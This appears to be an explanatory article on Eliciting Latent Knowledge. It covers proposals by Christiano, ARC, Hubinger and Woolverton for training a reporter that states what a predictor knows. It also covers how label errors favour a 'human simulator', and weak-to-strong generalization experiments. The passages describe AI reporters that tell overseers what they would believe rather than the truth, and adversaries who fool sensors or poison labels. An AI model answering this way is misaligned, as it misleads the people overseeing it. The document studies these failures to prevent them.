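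Christiano's first formal version required these simulations to match people's probabilities exactly, which he considered unrealistic because human beliefs are inaccurate. He became more optimistic that something similar could work, but still thought it less likely than not.

Christiano and colleagues would have considered even a partly honest fastest reporter useful. It might contain an honest translator along with shortcuts that sometimes gave false answers. A person with AI assistance could try to learn the components that help a reporter do well under the penalty, in a form that people could use, and then use the translator without the shortcuts. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that they could improve the penalties enough for a typical bad reporter to contain such a translator.

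### Later approaches and results

By December 2022 the Alignment Research Center was looking for explanations of the predictor's outputs instead of concentrating on fast reporters. Its *Finding gliders in the game of life* illustrates the approach with two sensors that detect whether a cell is alive. They are 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and each detects a live cell 0.1% of the time. If they were independent, the second would detect a live cell exactly 100 steps after the first did on 0.0001% of steps. In the example, this happens on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often.

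Gliders passing both sensors explain the readings. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so it covers the distance between them in 100 steps. To decide whether a glider caused a new pair of readings, one can check whether the five cells appeared and had a clear path. This explanation refers to the cells and doesn't need a model of what people would believe.

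The Center had hoped that the simplest explanation for the training data would identify the right structure in general. It thought this worked better than other penalties on reporters, but not always, so it switched to a method that flags a new case as a possible anomaly if some explanation accounts for most of the training data but not for that case.

A theorem shows why developers need some way to choose between reporters that perform equally well. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that if training does not favor any one of the systems that give optimal answers on the training data, it may produce a system that simulates its evaluator. This can happen even if the evaluator made no mistakes during training, whenever they would make mistakes in some other situation. For example, an engineer might correctly label every piece of code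 in the training set but miss subtle bugs in later code. A system trained on those labels could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say.

The theorem doesn't rule out a penalty on computation, because the penalty would make training favour one reporter over another, but it doesn't show which one. Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI system and its developers use the same variables to describe the world, which removes the work of translating between them. They also assume that every system makes the best possible use of its model of the world, and they leave aside differences in available computation. The comparison in the example with 10^13 variables depends on the work of both translation and inference, so their result doesn't settle it.

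## When the predictor has already computed the labeler's answer

Choosing the smallest reporter, as Christiano proposed, can select the wrong one even when translating would take less computation than simulating the labeler. A reporter needs no gates to copy a value that is already in the predictor's activations. If one of those values is the answer the labeler would give, the smallest reporter copies it. Christiano called this the biggest problem with his proposal.

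Suppose a guard watches the same video as the labeler and notes every minute whether the diamond is on the pedestal. The guard rings an alarm if the diamond is missing, so the predictor has to forecast the guard's notes to predict the alarm. In every training case the notes are correct. An honest reporter might need 2,000 gates to work out from the predicted positions of objects whether the diamond is there, whereas copying the predicted note takes none. When a perfect fake screen hides a theft, the guard writes "present" and the reporter repeats it. Inspecting the reporter alone would not reveal this problem, because the model of the person is in the predictor.

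### How the answer could get there

Christiano listed several ways this could happen. The predictor may be forecasting people who, like the guard, happen to be thinking about the question. Someone might also compute good answers on purpose, as an attack on the training process. A thief who knows how the developers train reporters could write correct answers on a whiteboard during every training case, then write "the diamond is safe" on the day of the theft. Unlike the guard, the thief isn't limited to mistakes the labeler would make.

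The predictor might also compute only part of what a human simulator needs. For example, if it already works out which objects in a picture people would notice, the simulator can reuse that result and needs fewer gates of its own. The predictor may also have to forecast other question-answering systems. One simple method could be to compute the answers that would score best in those systems' training. Christiano found it "totally unclear" whether that would take less work than answering honestly.

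He did not think any of these routes was especially likely. He objected that the proposal relies on the predictor never computing anything inconvenient, which he did not expect to hold in the worst case.

The predictor is at a disadvantage because it runs before anyone asks the question. It would need an answer ready for every possible question, and 1,000 places at 1,000 moments already make a million questions for each kind of object. But Christiano feared that it could often prepare these answers by describing much of its state in ordinary language. A guard's two-page report could answer thousands of questions, and a reporter would need only simple reading skills to use it.

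One response is to make good answers too hard to prepare in advance. Developers could judge the answers with the help of a model as large as the predictor, so the checks get harder as the predictor grows. The predictor might then be unable to store answers that pass. Christiano's other responses change what the reporter is penalized for.

### Charging for everything behind the answer

The predictor must usually forecast that there is a cat in the room before it can forecast that someone will write "there is a cat in the room". Christiano therefore considered penalizing the reporter for all the computation behind its answer, including the predictor's.

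Suppose the predictor takes 10 million steps to work out where the cat is and another 30 million to work out what the observer writes. An honest reporter that adds 100,000 steps of translation takes 10.1 million steps in total. A reporter that copies the observer's note takes 40 million.

The weakness is that the reporter may do better by ignoring the predictor. Training selects the predictor partly for simplicity, so it may be slow. If a calculation designed for speed can find the cat in 2 million steps, a reporter that starts from scratch has a lower total than either of the other reporters. Such a reporter has to learn its own model of the world, and its answers don't depend on what the predictor has worked out. Christiano set the idea aside for a while for this reason.

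Christiano and colleagues later described a version in which the reporter chooses which activations to read. The reporter is penalized for the computation that produced those activations and for its own computation. They expected the penalty on its own computation to stop it from rederiving everything from the inputs. In the cat example, however, the 2 million steps already include the reporter's own computation, so this penalty helps only if the reporter can't do the work much faster than the predictor.

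The honest reporter has a clear advantage when the predictor works through events in order. Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen and takes the diamond at minute 10 of an hour-long video, and the screen rips at minute 50. The honest reporter can answer once the predictor has reached minute 10. The human simulator has to wait for the rest of the hour, because a clue that changes the labeler's mind could still appear.

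But sometimes the labeler's belief is settled before the truth is. Suppose a robber tampers with the camera at minute 5 so that it will always show the diamond, and will decide at minute 40 whether to steal it. At minute 5 nobody can tell whether the theft will happen, but it is already certain that the labeler won't notice one. A reporter could stop as soon as it finds an argument that the diamond is safe or that the labeler will believe it is safe. With correct labels, this rule makes no mistakes in training, and it sometimes answers sooner than waiting for the truth would. Training can therefore select a reporter that follows this rule, which will report at minute 5 that the diamond is safe.

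Entrants in the prize contest proposed other limits on what the reporter reads. The Alignment Research Center found that the same counterexample applies to any reporter that can choose which activations to read as it goes, since it may need fewer activations to determine what the labeler believes than to determine what is true. Fixing a small set of activations for each question avoids this. But a predictor might list facts in an order that depends on when it worked them out, and then no small fixed set will always contain the answer. Showing each reporter a random selection of activations doesn't help either if almost every selection that allows honest translation also allows simulation.

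Another entry proposed compressing the predictor's state until it could still be used to answer a chosen set of questions but no longer revealed what the labeler would see. The Center replied that the most compact state might record only what a person would believe about those questions. That would discard everything in the predictor that means nothing to people, including information an honest reporter needs. The Center was unsure whether such a compression could run in a reasonable time, and expected the best practical compression to translate honestly in some places and imitate people in others.

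Another way to use the order of computation is to change the predictor's state and rerun the later computation. Developers would make the smallest change that turns the reporter's answer from "present" to "absent", then check whether its other answers still make sense. If the reporter copies the guard's note, changing only the note produces a guard who rings the alarm although the diamond is still there. The Center's counterexample is a reporter that checks one fixed part of the state. If that part looks normal, the reporter simulates the labeler. If someone has altered it, the reporter decodes the alteration as a description of an imagined change and gives the answers a person would give about it. Altering this part is then the smallest change, and every later answer looks plausible.

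### A circuit that states everything it believes

Christiano's next proposal replaces the reporter with a circuit C that receives the predictor's input and produces a whole set of beliefs about the situation in human terms. C has almost no reused parts. Its beliefs must be consistent with one another, even on matters that people can't judge. Its beliefs about future observations must also match the predictor's forecast, which is meant to make C describe what the predictor believes. Developers would then look for a circuit that is both small and useful, though Christiano was unsure how to trade size against usefulness.

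The circuit he hoped for would follow the predictor's computation and translate the results. To see whether the circuit could copy answers instead, he imagined that someone in the predictor's model of the world had written a set of reasonable beliefs on a slip of paper.

If the slip has no effect on the observations, the smallest circuit leaves it out. The predictor may compute the slip only because it uses the same parameters everywhere, but C doesn't share parameters. C can directly do any calculation that led to the writing, without the gates for the writer, the pen and the paper.

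The slip may instead affect the observations because someone reads it and acts on it. If the slip already contains the correct observations, C can run the writer's calculation directly and again leave out the slip. Otherwise, C has to state both the beliefs on the slip and the events that follow from someone reading it, and these may conflict. For example, a guard reads on the slip that the diamond is in the vault and cancels a patrol, and the video later shows the diamond in a shop window. To match the forecast, C has to place the diamond in the shop, which contradicts the slip if C copies that too. Christiano thought there was "a pretty good chance" of finding a contradiction in such cases.

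A contradiction appears only if later observations reveal one. If the thief hides the diamond and no camera ever sees it again, "the diamond is in the vault" may be consistent with all of C's other statements. Leaving out the slip doesn't guarantee honest beliefs either, because C could reproduce the writer's mistaken reasoning along with the calculation. Under the proposal, C's size includes reasoning that the smallest reporter could copy without getting larger, but honest reasoning still has to be smaller.

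Matching the forecast is also demanding, because C needs separate gates for every step of the predictor's computation that affects the observations. Christiano wrote that "probably nothing like this can work", though he still felt that a strong penalty on computation was achieving something.

### Paying to show that the translation is right

The proposal to penalize a reporter for the computation needed to show that it is consistent also gives copying a large penalty. If a simulated guard writes down the right translation, a reporter that copies it has to show why the guard's notes behave as people expect the diamond to behave, which requires simulating the guard again, even though the predictor has already done so. Applying the guard's translation directly would take less computation, except for questions about the guard.

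Christiano's formal version assumes that the person and the predictor both use Bayes nets. For each variable v in the person's net, a correspondence specifies

- N(v), a group of variables in the predictor's net that is enough to determine v
- f_v, a function that computes the value of v from the values of that group.

The observations appear in both nets, and the correspondence must leave them unchanged.

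Each variable also needs an explanation E(v). This is a larger group of the predictor's variables that includes N(v) and the groups for all of v's parents, which are the variables that directly influence v in the person's net. To test an explanation, one picks random values for the variables in E(v) that have a parent outside it, and then uses the predictor's rules to sample the rest. Translating the results with f gives values for v and its parents. Over many samples, the probability of each value of v given its parents must be exactly what the person's net says. Training would choose the correspondence and explanations with the lowest value of

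the sum over all v of [work to sample E(v) + work to evaluate f_v].

For example, a person may believe that a diamond on the pedestal at minute 10 has a 99% chance of being there at minute 11. With an honest correspondence, explaining this could take 1,000 variables that describe the pedestal and its surroundings during that minute. With a correspondence based on the guard's notes, the explanation also has to include variables for the light reaching the guard's eyes and the reasoning behind each note. If there are 50,000 of these extra variables, the explanation requires about 51 times as much sampling.

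The rule about observations is meant to stop the reporter from replacing the predictor with a faster model of its own. Suppose the predictor needs 1 million steps to produce the observations and a faster model needs 200,000. The correspondence has to use the predictor's observations, so the explanation of them must include the predictor's million steps, and adding the faster model brings the total to 1.2 million. An honest correspondence that reuses the predictor's steps and adds 50,000 steps of translation totals 1.05 million. This comparison leaves out the other explanations, and Christiano remained worried that recomputing everything might give a lower total.

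### What the justification proposal leaves open

The probabilities must match exactly, so even a perfect simulation of the world would fail if it gave 98.7% where a person expects 99%. Developers therefore need a rule for how much extra computation a closer match is worth.

Random starting values are also a problem because atoms placed at random in a room almost never form a dog or a cat, so they can't show that dogs bark at cats. Drawing each variable from its usual range isn't enough, because a dog's parts must also be arranged correctly. But if the reporter may specify any relationship between variables, it can specify that the guard's notes are accurate and then copy them.

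Explanations may also overlap, with thousands of them using the same facts about light and solid objects. Counting the shared steps every time could favour a strange correspondence that avoids the overlap. Counting them only once is worse, because a single simulation of the guard could then support every copied answer. The table shows this with invented numbers for 1,000 concepts. The honest explanation of each concept takes 10,000 steps, 4,000 of which are common to all the explanations. Each copied answer needs the same million-step simulation of the guard.

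| How overlapping work counts | Honest correspondence | Copying the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Charged for every concept | 10 million steps | 1 billion steps |
| Charged once | About 6 million steps | 1 million steps |

Christiano also suggested a looser version that doesn't match one net to another. Training would minimise the sum of the reporter's errors on the questions and the work needed to verify that its answers are consistent. This removes some strong assumptions about how the predictor works, but it leaves open what the consistency condition is and what counts as verifying it.

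Christiano and colleagues developed a related idea of choosing a reporter together with the reason it is consistent. For example, two neurons in the predictor might represent the diamond's presence at minute 10 and at minute 11, with a strong connection from one to the other. That connection is a short reason for consistency, and it is in the predictor. A human simulator is consistent largely because it searches for a story that fits what people expect, so the reason is in the reporter.

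They suggested preferring short reasons, or reasons that depend on the predictor. They also considered treating the reason as evidence that the reporter has matched the right concepts. If one reporter in a million matches them, the reason has to be more than a million times more likely for a correct reporter than for a random one. This approach probably excited them most in 2021, but they had no precise definition of a reason.

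The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes a method of flagging cases that the usual explanation doesn't cover. This method uses reasons without having to translate them. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston and colleagues (2025) tried a variety of detectors on language models built to have hidden knowledge. Some worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

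The trade-off between the length and quality of an explanation is still disputed. One argument in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* is that ordinary training already makes a similar trade-off. A network can't store "apples fall down", "pears fall down" and every similar fact separately, but training finds a workable balance between memorising facts and learning a general rule. This is a reason to expect that a suitable measure exists, but it doesn't supply one. Christiano has since returned to the Center as executive director, and in *Returning to ARC* he says his main focus is finding explanations of what networks do and using them to detect misalignment.

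### The circuit distillation prior

In 2022 Hubinger and Kate Woolverton proposed another approach, which rewards a reporter for how much it reveals about the predictor. Their proposal builds on the earlier suggestion to penalize reporters that work with many different predictors.

Let c(x) be the number of gates in x, M the predictor and f a reporter that answers the training questions correctly and consistently. The prior gives f a weight that is the product of two probabilities. One is 2^(−c(f)), which falls as the reporter gets larger. The other is the chance that a predictor drawn from the same size-based prior would be M, given that f answers correctly when connected to it. If m(f) is the size of the smallest predictor with which f would answer the training questions correctly, the negative base-2 logarithm of the weight is roughly

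c*(f) = c(f) + c(M) − m(f).

The penalty on the reporter f counts f itself and the part of the predictor M that f doesn't already imply. Hubinger and Woolverton call this the circuit distillation prior, because the second probability measures how hard it is to recover, or "distil", M from the requirement that f works.

Since c(M) is the same for every reporter, only c(f) − m(f) matters. The honest reporter H computes almost none of the answers itself, so it works only if they are already present in the form it expects. Hubinger and Woolverton therefore take m(H) to be c(M). The human simulator S borrows the predictor's model of people and does its own inference, so m(S) is only the size of that model. The honest reporter has the lower total if

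c(H) − c(M) < c(S) − c(people),

which is the same as

c(H) < c(S) + c(M without people).

A plain penalty on circuit size requires c(H) < c(S). The new condition lets the honest reporter be larger than S by up to the size of everything in the predictor apart from the people.

Suppose the predictor has 1,000,000 gates, of which 300,000 model people, and the simulator has 600,000. The honest reporter can then have up to 1,300,000 gates. The table compares several reporters, including a simulator designed to qualify for the allowance by checking the predictor.

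| Reporter | Its size, c(f) | Smallest predictor it works with, m(f) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, smaller translation | 1,200,000 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Honest, larger translation | 1,500,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Human simulator | 600,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Simulator that checks the predictor | 1,310,000 | 1,000,000 | 310,000 |

The checking simulator stores a copy of the predictor's 700,000 gates that don't model people. It compares this copy with the predictor it is given and outputs nonsense if they differ, so it works only with the real predictor. The same trick defeated the earlier proposal when the predictor had a short description. Here, each gate checked adds one gate to the reporter and one to the smallest predictor it works with, so the two additions cancel. Nothing offsets the 10,000 gates that organise the check and produce the nonsense.

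A simulator could check only the predictor's size. Under the earlier proposal, this earns the full reward because no smaller predictor passes the check. It earns nothing under the exact form of the new prior, because about 2^1,000,000 predictors have that size, and knowing the size still leaves a million bits to specify. The approximate formula doesn't account for this. Hubinger and Woolverton correct it by adding random gates to any smaller predictor, so that its size no longer distinguishes it.

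The prior also penalizes reporters that store facts they could look up in the predictor. Storing a fact makes a reporter less dependent on M, which reduces m(f). The prior therefore counts against the large lookup tables that other speed penalties can favour.

### Where the allowance runs out

A more efficient check would reduce the honest reporter's allowance further. A simulator might confirm that it has the right predictor by testing the results of some computations, without inspecting every gate. If the test takes 100,000 gates, the allowance falls from 700,000 gates to 100,000, and both honest reporters in the table lose to a simulator that uses the test.

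Hubinger and Woolverton thought such a test would be hard to build, but they could not rule it out. The test would have to use fewer gates than the part of the predictor it identifies, but its description couldn't be shorter than that part's. Otherwise "the smallest circuit that passes this test" would describe the predictor more briefly than the predictor itself, and training with a simplicity prior would already have found that shorter version.

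The prior also fails when the predictor's circuit is too small compared with the honest translation, as in the row with 1,500,000 gates. They considered this less likely with circuit size than with description length, since the predictor made of a few physical laws, for example, has a short description but a very large circuit.

Their comparison assumes that the simulator must infer for itself what the labeler would conclude. If the predictor has already made that inference, as with the guard's notes, their formula gives a much worse result for the honest reporter. Suppose the smallest circuit that can produce the training answers has 900,000 gates, 300,000 for the people and 600,000 for the inference. Adding the inference to the predictor brings it to 1,600,000 gates. A reporter that copies the answers needs almost no gates and works with any predictor that produces them, so its difference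 is about −900,000. The difference for the smaller honest reporter is 1,200,000 − 1,600,000 = −400,000, so the formula favors the reporter that copies.

A larger predictor doesn't reverse this. Hubinger and Woolverton point out that a substitute predictor could compute answers in the simulator's way and translate them back into the form the honest reporter reads. If translating back takes as many gates as translating, the same method works with the copied answers, and the substitute has 900,000 + c(H) gates. So m(H) can't exceed that number, and the honest reporter's difference can't fall below −900,000. At best, the honest reporter ties with the copying reporter, apart from the few gates that copying may need.

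## What errors in the training labels do

The comparisons of size and computation assumed perfect labels. Real labelers make mistakes, and the simulator gets a lower loss by reproducing them. With enough labels, this lower loss can outweigh a fixed advantage in size.

### The lowest loss goes to the labeler's answers

Question-answering networks commonly train on log loss. The network gives each possible answer a probability, and its loss on a label is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave that label. A label given probability 1/2 adds one bit of loss, and a label given 1/8 adds three.

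Suppose the training set includes 100 thefts hidden by a perfect fake screen. Asked whether the diamond is on the pedestal, the labeler answers "yes" in 98 cases and, by accident, "no" in the other two. A reporter that gives "yes" a probability of 98% has an average loss of 0.14 bits on these labels, and one that gives each answer 50% has an average loss of 1 bit. An honest reporter that gives "no" a probability of 98% has an average loss of 5.5 bits, although "no" is true in all 100 cases.

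In general, let p(y) be the probability that the labeler gives answer y on some input, and q(y) the probability that the reporter assigns to it. The expected loss is

−Σ p(y) log₂ q(y) = H(p) + D(p‖q).

H(p) is the entropy of the labeler's answers, a measure of how unpredictable they are, and no reporter can reduce it. D(p‖q) measures how far the reporter's probabilities are from the labeler's. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. The expected loss is therefore lowest when the reporter matches the labeler's distribution of answers given the input, whether or not those answers are true.

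Christiano concluded in 2021 that if developers keep collecting labels that contain some mistakes and do nothing about them, they end up with the human simulator, however strongly the prior favours honesty. The formula supports the slightly weaker conclusion that the answers come to match the labeler's, because a compiled imitation that gives the same answers as the simulator has the same loss.

### Random errors and systematic errors

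Some errors are unpredictable, such as clicking the wrong button. The standard model of them, random classification noise, flips each label with the same probability η, below one half, whatever the question. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains why this kind of noise preserves the ranking of models. A model that answers a share R of the questions wrongly disagrees with the noisy labels at the rate

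(1 − η)R + η(1 − R) = η + R(1 − 2η).

On the left, (1 − η)R is the share of questions with a wrong answer and a correct label, and η(1 − R) is the share with a right answer and a flipped label. With η at 10%, a reporter that is always right disagrees with 10% of the labels, and a reporter that is wrong 5% of the time disagrees with 14%. On average over many labels, more mistakes always mean more disagreement.

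Random noise slows learning. If each label has a probability η of being flipped, the number of labels that guarantees a good choice grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)², which is about 1.6 at 10% noise and 25 at 40%. But the noise gives the human simulator no advantage, because nothing in the input indicates which labels will flip. An honest reporter that gives its answer a probability of 1 − η already has the lowest possible log loss, and it still ranks the true answer highest.

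Label error rates usually vary from question to question. Under Massart noise, each question has its own flip rate, always below one half. The true answer is then still the most likely label on every question, so a model that always gives the more likely label is always right. But the noise can change how imperfect models rank. Suppose reporter A is wrong on 10% of questions, all of them about blurry videos where 45% of the labels are wrong. Reporter B is wrong on 5% of questions, all of them easy ones with correct labels. A's mistakes add only one percentage point to its disagreement with the labels and B's add five, so A fits the labels better despite making twice as many mistakes.

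The fake screen that nobody could detect breaks even the weaker condition, because the labeler is wrong about it almost every time. This can be true even if 99% of all labels are correct, because the error rate matters separately for each kind of case that the reporter can distinguish. A reporter that sees only the video can't distinguish a perfect fake from a genuine diamond, and "yes" is nearly always correct for such videos. The predictor's state contains the information needed to answer honestly, and that information also separates the fakes from the genuine cases. For a reporter that reads this state, the labeler's error is therefore predictable, because the fakes form a class whose labels are nearly always wrong.

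The same distinction applies to deliberate tampering. Diochnos considers an adversary who is offered a random share η of the examples and chooses which of their labels to flip. Choosing the model that disagrees with the fewest labels takes no more data against this adversary than against random noise, because the true label remains the majority label on every input. An adversary who can also choose the inputs is much more dangerous. If the adversary controls a share of ε/(1 + ε) of the examples or more, no learner can guarantee an error rate below ε. For an error rate below 5%, that share is about 4.8%. The adversary can present a rare kind of input with the wrong label as often as it appears with the right one, so the data can't show which label is true.

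Human labeling produces both systematic and random errors. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats a label as a measurement with a systematic part and a random part, and distinguishes errors caused by ambiguous items, an annotator's tendencies, and factors that fluctuate within one person. A model of the labeler can predict a tendency to trust the camera, but it mostly can't predict lapses of attention unless they follow a pattern, such as coming late in a shift.

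### How many labels cancel a 9,000-bit advantage

As the number of labels grows, systematic errors favor the human simulator more strongly over the honest reporter, while the difference in their description lengths stays the same. In Christiano's example, the simulator was 9,000 bits shorter than the honest reporter. For illustration, we can suppose instead that the honest reporter is 9,000 bits shorter and that the simulator predicts every label perfectly, including the wrong ones.

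The questions are yes/no questions, and a share e of the labels is wrong. The honest reporter knows the true answers but treats the errors as noise, so it gives the true answer a probability of 1 − e. Its loss is −log₂(1 − e) on a correct label and −log₂ e on a wrong one, which averages

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits per label. The simulator's loss is zero. After n labels the honest reporter has lost n · H(e) bits, and its advantage is gone when this reaches 9,000.

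| Share of labels that are wrong | Honest reporter's loss per label (bits) | Labels that cancel 9,000 bits | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.286 | about 31,000 | about 1,570 |
| 1% | 0.081 | about 111,000 | about 1,110 |
| 0.1% | 0.0114 | about 790,000 | about 790 |

Cutting the error rate from 5% to 0.1% makes errors 50 times rarer, but developers can use only about 25 times as many labels before the errors cancel the honest reporter's advantage. Each wrong label does more damage when errors are rare, because the honest reporter has given it a lower probability. About 1,570 wrong labels cancel the advantage at a 5% error rate, and about half as many do at 0.1%.

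Errors that the simulator can only partly predict have a weaker effect. Suppose the labeler is wrong half the time on a tenth of all questions, which the simulator can identify, and right on all the others. The overall error rate is again 5%. The simulator loses one bit on each label in that tenth, or 0.1 bits per label on average, so its gain falls from 0.286 to 0.186 bits per label and the crossover moves to about 48,000 labels.

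The calculation gives one bit of description the same weight as one bit of total loss. In the formula J = L + λ · C, where L is the average loss per label, λ is therefore 1/n and shrinks as the dataset grows. If developers instead keep λ fixed, the honest reporter has the lower J whenever 9,000λ exceeds H(e), however many labels there are. At an error rate of 5%, any λ above about 0.000032 is enough.

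A penalty this strong removes rare facts as well as rare mistakes, because both take bits to describe and affect few labels. With λ at 0.00004, a 100-bit rule for translating an unusual word adds 0.004 to the total. If the word appears in one question in a thousand, the rule can reduce the average loss by at most 0.001 bits, since guessing on a yes/no question loses only one bit. The honest reporter therefore has a lower total without the rule, however much data there is.

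### Fitting wrong labels without a model of the labeler

A network does not always have to reproduce the errors in its training labels, because the accuracy required of a minimal circuit can be lower than the accuracy of the labels. If 95% of the labels are correct and the circuit only has to match 94% of them, an honest reporter qualifies without copying any errors. If the circuit has to match 97%, an otherwise honest reporter must reproduce at least two-fifths of the errors.

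Lowering the required agreement with the labels also helps the human simulator. At 94%, the honest reporter has already used five of the six percentage points of disagreement allowed. A simulator that could match every label can use all six to save gates, by leaving out the parts of the human model that matter least.

Developers also have to know how accurate the labels are before they can set the requirement. When the errors are random, they can estimate this from the data, because the best model's disagreement with the labels approaches the noise rate, as Diochnos shows. The estimate fails when the errors are systematic, because a human simulator can agree with every label, which makes the labels look perfect.

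A reporter could also compute the true answer and store the exceptions where the labels are wrong. Listing the wrong labels one by one doesn't help, because picking out 1,570 of them among 31,000 labels takes about 9,000 bits, the same number the honest reporter loses by treating them as noise. But errors often share a cause. A rule such as "if a screen covers the pedestal, answer as though its picture were real" might take 300 bits. If 5% of the labels are wrong and the rule accounts for all of them, it saves more bits than it uses after about 1,050 labels. The reporter then fits every label and is still 8,700 bits shorter than the simulator, so collecting more labels of the same kind never gives the simulator an advantage.

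Such a reporter contains a fixed rule that reproduces the labeler's mistakes, but no model of the labeler. It gives false answers wherever the rule applies and true answers on a new trick that the rule doesn't cover. It is shorter than a simulator only if there are few kinds of mistake. If each kind needs its own 300-bit rule, thirty kinds take up the 9,000 bits, and beyond that a simulator that derives all the mistakes from one model of a person is shorter.

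Some wrong labels favour neither reporter. Christiano's example is a labeler who counts the chairs in a room and misses one that is hidden from view. If the predictor doesn't represent the hidden chair either, both reporters give the labeler's count. If it represents the chair but can't predict that this labeler will overlook it, the mistake is closer to random noise. The wrong label favours the simulator only if the predictor represents both the chair and the reason the labeler will miss it.

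Uncertainty in the predictor complicates this, because log loss also rewards matching the labeler's confidence. Suppose the predictor's state leaves a 30% chance that there is a fifth chair, and the labeler always answers "four" in such rooms. The honest reporter gives "four" a probability of 70% and loses about half a bit on each of these labels. The simulator gives "four" a probability of 100% and loses nothing, even though the predictor's state doesn't settle how many chairs there are.

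### Judging only clear-cut comparisons

Christiano did not expect perfect labels to be possible, but he hoped for labels "that aren't wrong in any way that the model can identify". He proposed that people compare the network's answers instead of writing answers for it to predict. The network would produce two answers to a question, and a person would record a judgement only when confident that one was worse. Honesty would then be at a disadvantage only when the person confidently judged a good answer to be the worse one.

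This also removes a pressure to model the labeler that exists even when the labels contain no mistakes. Many different sentences can answer the same question correctly, so a network that has to predict the labeler's exact words needs to know a good deal about how the labeler thinks. Here, a comparison between two correct answers in different words is not recorded.

Perfect fakes remain a problem because the labeler doesn't doubt them. A labeler looking at a clear picture of the diamond may confidently reject the true answer, "a thief has put up a screen", and accept "the diamond is on the pedestal". Christiano suggested questioning the network further, so that it explains how the labeler came to be wrong. The labeler would only need to find the explanation plausible enough to withhold judgement, without having to verify it.

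Withholding judgement avoids penalizing honest answers, but it also avoids penalizing a network that makes up elaborate stories about hidden thieves, as long as the stories are plausible. Christiano replied that training wouldn't favour such a network either, so the choice would depend on the prior, which the rest of his proposal was meant to correct. He also recommended not collecting labels where strong adversaries are trying to mislead the labeler. He thought the scheme still had many problems and was unsure whether they could be solved.

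In the crossover calculation, if skipping unclear cases reduces the share of predictable errors from 5% to 1%, developers can use 111,000 labels instead of 31,000 before the simulator overtakes. The remaining mistakes are ones the labeler made confidently, which are probably easier for a model of the labeler to predict than guesses on unclear cases.

### Students trained by weaker supervisors

Whether real networks copy a supervisor's errors is partly an empirical question. At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human labeler with a small language model. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, and a copy of the larger model on correct labels for comparison. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the student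 recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (larger model with correct labels − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the comparison model 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the other two. A student that imitated the supervisor perfectly would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining computation as the smallest. On 22 language datasets, a GPT-4-level student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered from almost nothing with the smallest supervisors to more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

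Students did copy their supervisors' errors. A student often agreed with its supervisor noticeably more often than the supervisor was right. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and a student agrees with it 80% of the time, the student must be repeating the supervisor's mistakes on at least 10% of questions. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data, as it began to fit those mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered a further 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding the peak requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues note that with infinite data, a student trained plainly on the weak labels should learn to imitate its supervisor perfectly, which agrees with the log-loss argument.

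Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues reduced copying further by training each student on a weighted average of the supervisor's label and the student's own yes-or-no prediction. For the largest students, the weight on their own prediction rose to 75%. At that weight, if the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 20% and the student leans towards "yes", the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

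Burns and colleagues also varied the kind of error while keeping the supervisor's accuracy fixed. In one experiment, the students were simple classifiers that read features from a language model's internal state, and each supervisor read a subset of the same features. A student could therefore reproduce its supervisor exactly, and students improved on their supervisors very little. When the researchers instead used correct labels and flipped enough of them at random to match the supervisor's accuracy, students did substantially better than their labels. In another experiment, the researchers flipped the labels of the longest questions, an error with a very short description, and students learned it much faster than they learned a weak model's errors.

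An extreme version included the supervisor's answer in the question, which made imitation trivial. Students then recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, down from around 20% on the original tasks. With the modified training target they recovered about 5%, down from around 80%. This resembles the case where the predictor has already computed the labeler's answer, and it limits what the more encouraging results can show. A pretrained language model may have no features for predicting a smaller model's mistakes, whereas a very capable system will probably have good features for predicting people. Burns and colleagues list this as one of the main differences between their experiments and humans supervising such a system.

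### Which errors reach the student

Later theory explains how a student can correct its supervisor without seeing the true labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts earlier explanations into three groups: the student has greater capacity, it trains under a heavier or different penalty, or it stops before it has absorbed the supervisor's errors. The paper itself analyzes students that train until they fit the supervisor's labels as well as they can. The result depends partly on how many examples the supervisor labels and how many features are available to the student.

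In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) proved that, in simple models, a student can outperform its supervisor in three ways. If the supervisor's penalty on its parameters is too weak and it has fitted noise, a student with a better-chosen penalty can smooth the noise away. A student can also do better if its penalty suits the task better than the supervisor's. Finally, a student can learn the easy features of a task from the supervisor and supply the hard ones from its own pretraining.

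A straight-line fit shows why the kind of error matters more than its size. Suppose the true relationship is a straight line and the student can only fit straight lines. A supervisor's errors may tilt the line or add wiggles around it. Given enough labels, the student averages out the wiggles but learns the tilt. The squared errors below are invented.

| Supervisor | Error from tilt | Error from wiggles | Supervisor's total error | Student's error |
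|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.6 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

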